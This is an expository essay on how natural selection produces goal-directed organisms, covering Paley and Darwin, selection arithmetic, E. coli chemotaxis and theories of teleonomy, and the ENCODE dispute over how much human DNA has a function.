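# Natural selection as a mindless process that produces goal-directed organisms

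## What natural selection is and what it has to explain

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring than others do. Charles Darwin set out the theory in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and it remains biologists' main explanation for why organisms suit their environments. That fit looks like design. An eye focuses an image onto a sheet of nerve cells, wings have the shape that flight needs, and a hungry animal that finds no food in one place tries another. An engineer designing a camera or an aeroplane has the result in mind beforehand, but on Darwin's theory nobody had the eye in mind. Selection consists of births, matings and deaths, and a trait spreads because of what it does for its bearers at the time, regardless of what it may lead to later. The theory therefore has to explain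 how a process with no aims produced organisms that seem to have many.

### Paley's watch and Darwin's answer

Before Darwin, the usual explanation was a designer, and the English clergyman William Paley made the most famous case for one in *Natural Theology* (1802). He argued that a person who picks up a watch and sees how its parts work together to tell the time will conclude that somebody made it, even without knowing who or how. He thought the eye called for the same conclusion. It has a series of transparent lenses, made of a different material from the rest of the body's surface. A black membrane lies behind them at exactly the distance where the light they bend comes into focus, and a large nerve connects the membrane to the brain. Paley held that chance can produce a wart or a pimple but has never produced an eye. He did not think gaps in anatomical knowledge weakened his argument,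 because anatomists could understand the lens without knowing what the spleen was for.

Darwin had once found this conclusive, but in *My Religious Belief*, a passage from his autobiography, he wrote that the argument "fails, now that the law of natural selection has been discovered". He gave his reasons in *Difficulties on Theory*, the sixth chapter of the *Origin*. Suppose that eyes vary a little, that offspring inherit the variations, and that a series of eyes runs from a very simple one to a perfect one, with every grade useful to its owner. Then selection can carry a lineage along the series, one small improvement at a time. He could learn nothing from fossils about the ancestors of the vertebrate eye, so he looked at living animals. Among the crustaceans and their relatives he found a range that starts with an optic nerve merely coated in pigment and goes up to eyes with a lens-shaped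 swelling in every facet. Squirrels gave him a similar series for gliding, from slightly flattened tails to a broad membrane that works as a parachute. Such a series shows that a path is possible, but not that any lineage took it, and Darwin warned against reading the wings of living birds as the actual steps by which flight evolved. He also wrote that his theory would fail if there were a complex organ that numerous slight modifications could not have formed. He knew of none, though the electric organs of fishes troubled him.

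### How a favoured variant spreads

A simple example is a large population of bacteria that reproduce by splitting, so that each daughter is a copy of its mother (biologists call such a population clonal). One cell in a hundred carries a mutation that lets it leave, on average, 5% more offspring per generation than the others. The population has *variation* because its cells are of two types. It also has *heredity*, the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. The resemblance here is exact, though selection can work with much less. The types differ in *fitness*, which is the expected number of offspring of a type, in the probability theory sense of "expected." In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten. Its fitness is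 five, although it will never leave exactly five.

A type can spread only if its advantage is heritable. If the one per cent had multiplied faster only because they landed on a patch of sugar, their daughters would do no better than any other cell once the sugar ran out.

Write p for the share of the population that carries the mutation. After one generation the new share is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p)).

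Starting from p = 0.01, this gives 0.0105 / 1.0005, or about 1.05%, which hardly looks like progress. The long run is easier to see in odds, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, because each generation simply multiplies the odds by 1.05. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. To get there they must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, and the number of generations this takes is

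ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 = 9.190 / 0.0488 ≈ 188,

or roughly 190. The mutation reaches 10% after about 50 generations, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150. Change is slow at both ends and fastest in the middle, where carriers gain a little over one percentage point per generation. For bacteria that divide every half hour the whole sweep takes four days. A species with one generation a year needs just under two centuries, which is still very little on the scale of evolution.

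Theorists call this model the replicator dynamics. Godfrey-Smith points out that it is an idealization even for bacteria, because it assumes perfect copying, no further mutation, no cells arriving from outside, and simultaneous reproduction by all the cells.

It also assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In real populations, an organism's number of offspring can differ from the expected number by chance, and biologists call the resulting change *drift*. Drift matters greatly to a new mutation because it begins in a single cell. Suppose the population stays the same size, so that an ordinary cell is equally likely to die or split in two. A cell with the 5% advantage then splits with probability 0.525, and the chance that its whole line eventually dies out is 0.475 / 0.525, so about 90% of mutations with this advantage are lost. Drift also strongly affects whole populations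 when a few individuals colonize a new place or only a few survive a disaster.

Godfrey-Smith is a little suspicious of the distinction between selection and drift. The "accidents" attributed to drift have ordinary physical causes, and cases differ in how much pattern there is in which organisms do well. A biologist who distrusts expected numbers of offspring can count actual offspring and still accept natural selection.

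### The sense in which variation is blind

The calculation assumes that a useful mutation has already occurred. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) calls mutations random, meaning only that an organism's needs don't affect which mutations it gets. A drought, for example, doesn't make mutations for saving water more likely. Most new mutations are harmful.

Variations that are random in this sense still have causes. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin imagined an architect building with uncut stones fallen from a precipice. Gravity, the kind of rock and the slope of the cliff determined the shape of every stone, but these causes had nothing to do with the architect's decision to put the wedge-shaped stones in the arches and the long ones over the doors.

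Nor does it mean that all mutations are equally likely. Ayala estimates that a given gene in a complex organism usually has a chance of mutating of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 each generation. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, by his figures, about one cell in a hundred million mutates to resist the antibiotic streptomycin. Among strains that need the amino acid histidine to grow, a mutation that removes the need is four times as common. Mutation can produce some changes more often than others and still be blind, because blindness rules out only that a change occurs because it would be useful. These differences in frequency can still affect the outcome, since selection can act only on the variants that occur.

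The idea of selection does not depend on mutations arising blindly. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection could also operate in a population whose new variations were biased toward useful traits. But if mutation is blind, it cannot by itself produce the close fit between organisms and their surroundings.

### Cumulative selection and adaptation

Hugo de Vries, the biologist who gave the word "mutation" its modern use, thought that selection could not be the source of the fit either. He wrote in 1906 that selection was only a sieve, which acts after each evolutionary step has occurred. He was right about a single round of selection, but not about *cumulative selection*, in which each round starts from copies of the last round's survivors. A laboratory example in Ayala shows why.

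A few *E. coli* cells that streptomycin kills and that cannot grow without histidine can multiply to two to three billion in a few hours. At the rates just given, 20 to 30 of these will resist the drug. Adding streptomycin kills the rest, and the survivors multiply to several billion, all resistant. On a plate that contains streptomycin but no histidine, most of these cells cannot reproduce, but about a hundred also carry the second mutation, which lets them grow without histidine, and they form colonies. Without the first round of selection, a single cell would have to acquire both mutations by chance. The probability of that is about four in ten million billion, so only about one culture in a million would contain such a cell.

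Selection raised the number of resistant cells from about 25 to several billion. It produced neither mutation, but it gave the second one billions of cells in which to occur and complete the pair. This is why Godfrey-Smith describes selection as an amplifier as much as a filter, and why the absolute number of suitable cells matters here, whatever their share of the population. The example depends on each mutation giving an advantage when it arose. If neither had helped without the other, the first round of selection would not have multiplied the cells that had only the first. Darwin insisted for the same reason that every grade of the eye be useful to its owner.

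Paley had considered and rejected a version of selection in which every possible form of life had existed at some time, and the present animals and plants were simply the ones able to survive and breed. He objected that no such experiments are going on now, and that centaurs and nations of people without fingernails could have lived perfectly well, yet don't exist. He also thought that the survivors of a random collection would not fall into genera and species. These are good objections to a single great cull, but they don't apply to a theory in which small variations keep appearing in every generation. Each variation starts from a form that already exists, so most imaginable animals never arise. On Darwin's account, species fall into groups because they inherit a common plan from shared ancestors.

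An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. A trait can be useful now without being an adaptation. For example, the open seams in the skulls of young mammals make birth easier, and naturalists had thought that was their purpose. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles also have these seams, even though they hatch from eggs, which suggests that the seams did not originally spread because they eased birth. A trait that spread through a population by drift alone is also not an adaptation, even if it later becomes useful.

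### Three questions about purpose

People who discuss purpose in nature tend to conflate three questions: whether organisms have goals, whether the process that made them has a goal, and whether its products are the best possible. A person can consistently answer yes to any one of these and no to the other two.

Ayala firmly held that organisms are goal-directed. The kidney regulates the salt in the blood, and a mammal keeps its temperature steady by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold. None of this requires the animal to intend anything, least of all to reproduce. A bacterium that swims toward food is about the simplest organism that raises the question of goal-directedness, and it illustrates *teleonomy*, biologists' term for goal-directedness that selection produced without a plan. The dispute over how much human DNA has a function raises the same question about the parts of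 organisms.

Darwin wrote in *My Religious Belief* that he saw no more design in variation and selection than in the course the wind blows. Ayala agreed that evolution is not heading for any particular kind of organism, and that the result for a species may well be extinction. But he called selection end-directed in a weaker sense, because it results in increased reproductive efficiency. Even this weaker claim depends on selection reliably moving populations up some scale. The evidence includes Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory populations of *E. coli* and the mouse *t* haplotype, a stretch of chromosome that gets into more than its fair share of sperm although it harms the mice.

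Darwin denied that selection produces the best possible organisms. He argued that it tends to make an organism only as good as its competitors in the same country, or slightly better. The native species of New Zealand, for example, were already giving way to arrivals from Europe. The barbs on a bee's sting point backwards, so the bee cannot pull it out of many kinds of animal and tears out its own insides. Darwin suggested that the sting began as a tool for drilling in some remote ancestor, and that selection adapted it to its new use without perfecting it. It persists because stinging helps the colony even when it kills the bee. Parasitic wasps allow a sharper test of how close selection comes to the best possible, since theory predicts what proportion of a mother's offspring should be sons.

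All of this assumes that selection has occurred, but selection does not occur everywhere that things vary and some of them last. Bacteria, aspen groves and the cells of a single body meet its conditions to different degrees. The biosphere as a whole does not reproduce, and earthworms and beavers change the surroundings on which selection among them depends. Similar doubts arise outside biology about the AI models and prompts that people copy, AI agents in a simulated market, and an open ecosystem of AI tools.

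## A bacterium that swims to food: teleonomy and teleology

The bacterium *E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system, yet it swims toward sugars and amino acids and away from some harmful substances. Biologists understand the machinery of this behaviour, called chemotaxis, better than that of almost any other. This makes it a good case for asking what it means to say that an organism has a goal. Someone can always suspect that a bird's or a rat's goal sits in a part of the brain that nobody has examined, but *E. coli* has few unexamined parts where a goal could be.

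### How the cell climbs a gradient

A typical cell has about four long helical filaments called flagella, each turned by its own rotary motor. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line. This movement, called a *run*, lasts about a second. When a motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then runs again in a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer, but it runs longer before tumbling when the concentration of an attractant is rising.

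Suppose a cell in a narrow tube can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs average 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. An average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. It therefore drifts up the gradient at 4 micrometres per second, a fifth of its swimming speed. A population of such cells moves steadily up the gradient, even though each cell spends 40% of its time swimming down it.

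A cell could detect a rise either by comparing the concentration at its two ends or by comparing the present with the recent past. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, makes the comparison over time. They rapidly mixed swimming cells into a solution that contained more attractant but had the same concentration everywhere. Although there was no gradient to detect, the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming up a steep one. Later experiments showed that *E. coli* in effect compares the last second with the three or so seconds before it.

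A handful of proteins carry out this comparison. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant on the outside and control an enzyme, CheA, on the inside. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. Another protein soon removes the phosphate, so the motors always respond to a recent signal. When the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, the motors reverse less often, and the run goes on.

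With this pathway alone, a cell in a uniformly rich broth would hardly ever tumble, and it would respond the same way to good and bad directions. A slower reaction prevents this. One enzyme makes the receptors more active by adding small chemical tags called methyl groups, and another removes them. After the concentration rises, methyl groups accumulate until the receptors are as active as before and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. The methyl groups act as a memory of the recent concentration, while binding reflects the present one.

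Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, in *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks* (1997), asked how the activity could return to the same level so exactly, given that cells differ in how much of each enzyme they contain. In their model, one enzyme adds methyl groups at a constant rate r. The other removes them only from active receptors, at a rate proportional to the receptors' activity a. The number of methyl groups, m, then changes at the rate

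dm/dt = r − ba,

where b measures how fast the second enzyme works. The number stops changing when a = r/b. The concentration of attractant does not appear in that expression, so the resting activity is the same in thin broth as in rich broth. Suppose that r/b is one third and that a rise in aspartate cuts the activity to one tenth. Removal slows to three tenths of its former rate while addition continues as before, so methyl groups build up until the activity is back at one third. Cells with different amounts of enzyme have different resting levels, but each returns to its own. Uri Alon and colleagues confirmed this in 1999 by making cells produce widely varying amounts of the enzyme that adds methyl groups. The cells' tumbling rates and the time they took to adapt changed a great deal, but they still returned precisely to their starting rates.

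Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues (2000) recognized this arrangement as integral feedback, which engineers use to hold a car at a set speed on a hill. If a* stands for the resting level r/b, the equation becomes

m(t) = m(0) + b ∫ (a* − a) dt,

which means that the methyl groups add up all the past departures from the resting level. Yi and colleagues also showed that a system needs something equivalent to this if its exact return is to survive changes in its components.

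### Persistence, plasticity and methyl-aspartate

In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes both and their difficulties. A system has *plasticity* if it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. It has *persistence* if changes inside it compensate for disturbances and so keep it on course. Nagel's example was how the human body regulates the water in its blood.

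*E. coli* has both, within limits. Cells released at different points around a source of aspartate gather near it, each by a different path. Collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell far off course within about ten seconds, but the cell compensates because its runs end sooner in a worse direction than in a better one. It can also still find its way when the background concentration is much higher, because the methyl groups reset the receptors. But a cell that has reached a small local peak cannot detect a higher one further off.

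*E. coli* also climbs gradients of methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food, because the compound resembles aspartate closely enough to bind to the same receptor. Julius Adler had shown in 1969 that sensing a chemical is separate from using it. Mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam toward it, and some readily digested chemicals did not attract cells. The mechanism tracks the binding of certain molecules to certain receptors, which usually went with food in the places where *E. coli* evolved.

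It is hard to say what the goal of the swimming is. It could be food, aspartate or occupied receptors, and Nagel's tests can't distinguish among them, because in ordinary conditions a cell that gets closer to one gets closer to all three. Looking for a feedback loop doesn't help much, because the methylation loop holds receptor activity steady, and nobody thinks that a bacterium swims in order to keep its receptors one-third active. Okasha argues more generally that what a process actually does is compatible with many different goals.

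A case that the philosopher Larry Wright described in 1973 has the same structure. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps them at a roughly constant light intensity, and experimenters can steer them with lamps. Wright concluded that constant light was the goal of the behaviour, while its function was to keep the supply of oxygen constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, since the advantage probably lies in avoiding predators, but he accepts that the goal and the function of a behaviour can come apart. On that way of speaking, the goal of chemotaxis is a high concentration of attractant and its function is feeding. (Function here means the effect for which selection favoured the trait, which is only one of the senses biologists give the word.)

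The tests also admit systems that are not goal-directed. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone pushes it away it rolls back. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that no simple physical law tie the disturbance to the compensation. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure, but chemotaxis shows what Nagel meant. The aspartate gradient does not pull the cell the way gravity pulls the marble down the bowl. Rising concentration leads to longer runs because of how the cell's proteins connect, and they could have connected so that it led to shorter ones. When the concentration of a repellent rises, the cell does tumble sooner.

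Ayala excluded systems like the marble, such as a pendulum at rest and an elastic solid, on different grounds. He considered a feature end-directed if it is useful to the system that has it and if this usefulness explains why the system has it. Being at rest is of no use to a pendulum. The chemotaxis proteins meet Ayala's criterion because they helped ancestral cells feed, which is why present cells have them. They meet it even in a dish of methyl-aspartate, where they don't help the cell. But the criterion depends on history, so nobody can apply it just by watching the cell swim.

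### Bacteria that regained their flagella

Whole populations can show something that looks like persistence too. In *Evolutionary Resurrection of Flagellar Motility via Rewiring of the Nitrogen Regulation System* (2015), Tiffany Taylor and colleagues took the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and deleted the gene for FleQ, the master regulator that switches on the genes for building flagella. The cells could no longer swim. They then placed the cells on soft agar, a gel loose enough to swim through. As the cells used up the nutrients around them, any mutant that could move would reach fresh food and multiply. Within 96 hours the populations were swimming again.

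The bacteria regained the ability to swim in two mutational steps, and replicate populations repeatedly followed the same path. The cells have another regulator, NtrC, which is distantly related to FleQ and normally controls genes for taking up nitrogen. The first mutations greatly increased the amount of NtrC in its active, phosphorylated form, and the surplus switched on the flagellar genes as well. This restored some swimming but upset the cells' handling of nitrogen. A second mutation then changed NtrC itself, so that it acted less on the nitrogen genes and more on the flagellar ones.

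The experiment shows that selection can rewire a control network quickly, in few steps, and in much the same way each time. It does not show how a flagellum could evolve from nothing, since the cells still had every gene for the structure and lacked only the regulator that switched those genes on. They also happened to have a related regulator, and the experimenters had set up conditions that strongly favored movement.

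These *Pseudomonas* populations regained swimming without anything like the bacterium's feedback loop. A cell that drifts off course corrects itself with a mechanism it already has, but no mechanism in the population detected the loss of swimming and corrected it. Mutations occurred, most cells stayed where they were, and the descendants of a few mutants took over. If food had been plentiful everywhere on the plate, swimming would have brought little advantage, and the damage to nitrogen uptake would have put the first mutants at a disadvantage.

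### A new word for an old idea

Biologists coined "teleonomy" to replace *teleology*, the explanation of things by their ends, which had become disreputable. If reaching the aspartate ahead explains why the cell is swimming now, a future event seems to be causing a present one. People traditionally avoided this problem by invoking a designer or a special vital force.

Another solution came from engineering. In his doctoral thesis, *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces teleonomy partly to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They proposed that teleological behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal produces a correction. On this definition, a torpedo homing on a ship and a cat chasing a mouse do the same kind of thing.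 The three men knew that cats and torpedoes are built very differently, but Nahas points out that in their view this didn't matter, because they were comparing only how each behaves toward its surroundings. Their paper became the founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. For a time, Wiener's circle considered calling itself the Teleological Society.

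In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognize that a system is directed toward an end without implying that the end causes anything. He blamed Aristotle for the idea that ends are causes. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, argues that this was a mistake, because Aristotle distinguished the end a thing serves from the cause that produces it. The personality psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in 1937 to describe people by what they habitually try to do, without supposing that some inner trait makes them do it.

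Hennig thinks Pittendrigh and Allport both made a useful distinction between describing something as directed toward an end and explaining it by that end. A biologist has to notice that bacteria gather around food before asking whether natural selection explains it. If a theory is built into the description, anyone who abandons the theory has to describe the facts again.

Later writers used "teleonomy" for different things. The evolutionary biologist George Williams used it to name a branch of science, the study of adaptation. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod used it for a property of living things, whose objective, in his view, is to conserve and multiply their species. Ayala observed that biologists commonly used "teleonomic" for self-regulating mechanisms. He preferred to keep "teleology" and say which meaning he intended.

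These usages differ on whether a hand or a thermostat counts as teleonomic. Monod's teleonomy includes the hand, because it is part of a living thing's equipment, and excludes the thermostat. The self-regulating sense includes the thermostat and excludes the hand, which regulates nothing. Ayala thought the hand was clearly end-directed and took this as a reason not to rely on the word "teleonomy".

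The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr accepted neither. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he defined a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He used "program" to mean coded or prearranged information that guides a process toward an end. A hand is not a process, so it cannot be teleonomic, though it can carry out teleonomic activities. Mayr was once willing to include some human artefacts but later decided that these were only analogies.

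### Mayr's program

Mayr's definition doesn't require a future goal to cause present behaviour, because the program is a material thing that exists before the behaviour starts. A migrating bird flies south because of what is already in its genes and nervous system. Natural selection produced that program by favouring ancestors whose programs helped them survive and reproduce.

It also let him deal with the marble. Mayr called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches an end point merely through natural laws, as when a stone falls to the ground or a hot piece of iron cools. He said that such processes have end points but no goals. One critic had objected that a stone could equally well be "programmed" to fall, because its fall is predictable. Mayr answered that, by the same argument, a stone that falls and kills a hiker would be programmed to kill. He also thought that feedback, which makes a process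 more precise, matters less than whatever starts the goal-seeking.

Some programs are "closed", with complete instructions in the DNA, while others are "open" and take in information during the organism's life. A young gosling, for instance, inherits a tendency to follow a parent but has to learn from experience which object to follow. *E. coli*'s chemotaxis looks like a closed program, and Mayr counted a bacterium's movement toward oxygen as goal-directed.

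Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is as programmed as anything in the body but has no goal. Mayr was willing to count some reflexes as teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye, but he suspected that the knee jerk was an irrelevant by-product, like the sound of the heart. Nagel also argued that biologists judge whether a process has a goal by watching it, since they can't see any program. Okasha thinks Nagel confuses how people recognize a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed.

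Okasha's own objection is more serious. Genes matter to all these processes, but a genome is not a set of instructions that starts a process and runs it to the end. Which genes are active often depends on signals from the cell's surroundings, so he regards "program" as at best a metaphor. Mayr conceded that biologists infer a program from the behaviour it is supposed to control, so when they know nothing else about the mechanism, "program" is only a name for what they want to explain.

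The mechanism of chemotaxis is known, but the program is still difficult to find. The genes specify receptors, enzymes and motor parts, whose arrangement produces the drift toward aspartate, but no gene contains a description of the destination. Mayr also expected a teleonomic process to stop when it reaches its goal, but a cell at the top of a gradient keeps running and tumbling at its usual rate.

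### Fact, bias or heuristic

There is a case for dropping the word "teleonomy" altogether. Pittendrigh needed it when biologists regarded teleological explanation as disreputable, and philosophers have since removed much of the reason for that view. A biologist who says that fish have gills because gills let them breathe means that gills spread in the past because they let earlier fish breathe. The cause comes before the effect, so nobody has to avoid the explanation. That leaves "teleonomy" as a synonym for goal-directedness with at least four competing definitions. Hennig compares merely preferring the word to saying "hearing impaired" instead of "deaf", because both expressions refer to the same thing and one is more acceptable in public. He would keep "teleonomy" as a descriptive term. But that helps only if biologists can agree on which processes to describe as goal-directed, and their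 definitions differ on this.

Okasha asks whether there is any fact about goals to agree on. Attributions of goals might state objective facts, reflect a human bias, or be useful without being literally true.

The problem with the first reading is that the processes usually listed as goal-directed vary so much. They include a tadpole developing into a frog, a body controlling its temperature, an animal migrating, and a person writing an article. A biologist who learns how one of these works learns nothing about how the others do. Okasha thinks they would form a natural kind only if they shared some internal feature. His best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

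Chemotaxis fits his suggestion badly. The methyl groups on the receptors can reasonably be said to represent the concentration a few seconds ago. The cell compares the current concentration with that earlier one, and never with the place or the food it will end up at. A defender could reply that evolution has built the goal into the wiring of the whole system, but then it is unclear how representing a goal differs from having a mechanism that usually reaches it.

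Okasha also cites psychological studies which suggest that people are biased from an early age towards seeing intention and purpose where there is none. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* take long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way, which looks like planning. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Explaining the detours as planned would have led researchers away from this mechanism.

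Researchers who study animal minds therefore use a stricter definition of goal-directed behaviour, which requires an animal to act from something like a belief and a desire. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests for this by teaching a rat to press a lever for a reward and then making the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. He thinks rats can pass this test. *E. coli* keep swimming toward methyl-aspartate, which is roughly equivalent to the devalued reward because the bacteria can't use it as food.

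Talk of goals works better as a heuristic. Evolutionary biologists often say that an animal "wants" something when they mean that a behaviour evolved because of its effects. Okasha defends this practice on condition that the organism's traits mostly serve a single overall end. A biologist who thinks of *E. coli* as "wanting" food would expect it to have receptors for nutrients common in its surroundings, and would look for them. In the dish of methyl-aspartate, the same reasoning gives the wrong answer, and the biologist has to examine how the receptors work instead.

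Philosophers disagree even about which reading Mayr held. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, takes him to be an error theorist, someone who thinks judgements about natural purpose are systematically false. Woodford bases this on a 1961 paper in which Mayr explained a warbler's migration by its physiology and ancestry. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Mayr's 1992 article. There he avoids the words "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants, but he treats "goal-directed" as a plain description and calls goal-directed processes perhaps the most characteristic feature of living organisms.

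### Organisms as agents

Some philosophers and biologists think this account treats organisms too much like machines. Nahas argues that cybernetics and teleonomy share an "artifact model", which treats organisms as if they were designed devices. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it or uses it for that, whereas an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces by its own activity, and nobody gave it those ends. Aristotle and Kant both took this to be the difference between living things and artefacts, and Nahas thinks the feedback theory leaves it out. In his view, a goal has to belong to an agent, and the torpedo has a target only because people built it and launched it at one.

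Nahas builds on an "ecological" account of agency that the philosopher Denis Walsh developed in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). On Walsh's view, organisms respond to their surroundings as opportunities and obstacles in relation to their goals, and biologists can observe this as directly as anything else about organisms. Nahas adds that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many activities that fit together over its life cycle. For *E. coli*, these would include feeding, growing and dividing as well as swimming. On this account, it is natural to say that the cell in the methyl-aspartate case is making a mistake, because its behavior does not serve its way of life.

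A Darwinian can also call it a mistake, because the receptors evolved by leading cells to food and here they fail to. That standard comes from the history of selection and doesn't require an agent. The ecological account also relies on the notion of pursuing something, which is what the feedback theorists were trying to explain. Nahas grants that the account takes agency as an observable fact and risks leaving it unclear when the idea applies. The main rival account locates purpose in how an organism's parts maintain one another. It is more definite about the physical basis, but he thinks it explains less of what organisms do. Neither criticism refutes the view that organisms are agents, but that view has yet to change the explanation of why a run lasts longer when aspartate is rising.

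Peter Corning, who has led the recent revival of the term "teleonomy", argues that purposive behaviour is a cause of natural selection as well as a product of it, because what organisms do affects which of them survive. This is true, but few Darwinians would deny it. If birds that migrate leave more young than birds that stay, selection acts on differences in migration, and Mayr would have agreed. The claim has more force where organisms alter their surroundings and so change the selection acting on their descendants.

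The neo-Aristotelian philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot ground purpose in the characteristic life cycle of a species, without appealing to evolution. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. One can know this without knowing how wolves evolved, much as people before Darwin knew what eyes were for. Woodford uses their approach to attack the idea that reproduction is the ultimate aim of every organism. He denies both that reproduction serves any purpose and that evolutionary biology can identify the ultimate explanation of natural purpose.

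Ayala held the opposite view. He distinguished the immediate end of a feature, such as breathing for gills, from the ultimate end to which all features contribute or once contributed, reproductive success. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ayala's ultimate end explains why *E. coli* cells have chemotaxis proteins, because the answer depends on how many descendants their ancestors left. As Ayala himself said, this does not mean that a cell intends to have descendants. Nothing in its receptors or motors registers how many it will have.

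## How much human DNA has a function: two theories of function

In September 2012, an international consortium reported that about 80% of the human genome has a biochemical function. The genome is roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, long, and only about 1.2% of it codes for proteins. Many biologists had thought that most of the rest was *junk DNA*, which does nothing for the organism, and some news reports said the new result had disproved this. Within months, other biologists replied that the 80% figure was at least five times too high. The two sides disagreed mostly about what a piece of DNA has to do to count as having a function, rather than about the measurements. Philosophers had been arguing about what functions are since the 1970s, often using the heart as their example.

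### What the 80% counts

*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported results from the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements project, or ENCODE. It defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or that shows a reproducible biochemical signature. These signatures include transcription, which is the copying of DNA into RNA, and the binding of transcription factors, which are proteins that help switch genes on and off. They also include chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. These marks differ between active and inactive regions of DNA. The consortium looked for these signatures in 147 types of human cell.

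Transcribed RNA covered 62% of the genome and histone marks covered 56%. Adding the smaller classes and counting overlaps once gave a total of 80.4%. Without RNA and the broad histone marks, the total was 44%. The strictest count was 8.5% and included only the short sequences where regulatory proteins appear to touch the DNA. A base counted toward the 80% if it showed any one of these signs in any one cell type, so testing more cell types could only raise the figure. Discover's *ENCODE* quotes Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, as expecting the figure to reach 100%.

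### Conserved sequences, onions and lungfish

The critics preferred to judge function by evolutionary evidence. If a mutation damages something useful, its carriers leave fewer offspring and the mutation tends to disappear. Because of this *purifying selection*, useful sequences change more slowly than useless ones as species diverge. Biologists can line up the genomes of humans, mice, dogs and other mammals and estimate how much of the sequence has changed less than expected by chance.

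*Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 5% of the genome is under strong constraint by this method. Methods that allow for rapid turnover of useful sequences, or for sequences that matter only in some lineages, give 12 to 15%. Dan Graur and colleagues wrote an angry reply to ENCODE, *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). Science News' *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic* quotes their verdict that, as a map, ENCODE was "considerably worse than even Apple Maps". They also put the functional share of the genome below 15%.

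Their main complaint was that ENCODE had treated activity as function. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015), by Graur and two co-authors, repeats a colleague's illustration of the mistake. When a car hits a pedestrian, the hood injures the pedestrian and the pedestrian dents the hood, but injuring pedestrians is not the hood's function.

Critics also argue from genome size. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human. T. Ryan Gregory, who co-wrote *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), suggests that anyone who proposes a function for most human DNA should ask why an onion needs so much more of it. Even within the onion genus, some species have over four times as much DNA as others.

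Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, applied the same reasoning to ENCODE's method. Some lungfish have at least thirty times as much DNA as people. If ENCODE's tests found about as many functional elements in a lungfish as in a human, most of the lungfish's DNA would be junk by ENCODE's own standard, and it would be odd if humans had almost none. If the tests found thirty times as many, either lungfish are far more complicated than people or the tests detect a great deal that makes no difference to the animal. A lungfish might also spread the same functions over more DNA, a possibility that Doolittle and Brunet (2017) take seriously in *On causal roles and selected effects*. They still think that perhaps 90% of human DNA makes no contribution to fitness that depends on its sequence, and possibly no contribution at all. DNA could be useful as mere bulk, for instance by affecting the size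 of the nucleus, and comparisons of sequence would not reveal this, but someone would then have to explain why a lungfish needs so much bulk.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE. They argued that estimates of conservation are circular, because biologists often use old repeats as the neutral standard, and these might have functions too. They also pointed out that some large genomes arose when whole sets of chromosomes doubled. Both points are fair but limited. *Genomic indicators of gene function* notes that much of the genome is also indistinguishable from another neutral standard, the positions within genes where any of the four bases gives the same amino acid. The onion has a large genome but only the usual two sets of chromosomes. Mattick and Dinger's stronger argument is that regulatory DNA can keep working while its sequence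 changes, which is one reason for the higher estimates of constraint.

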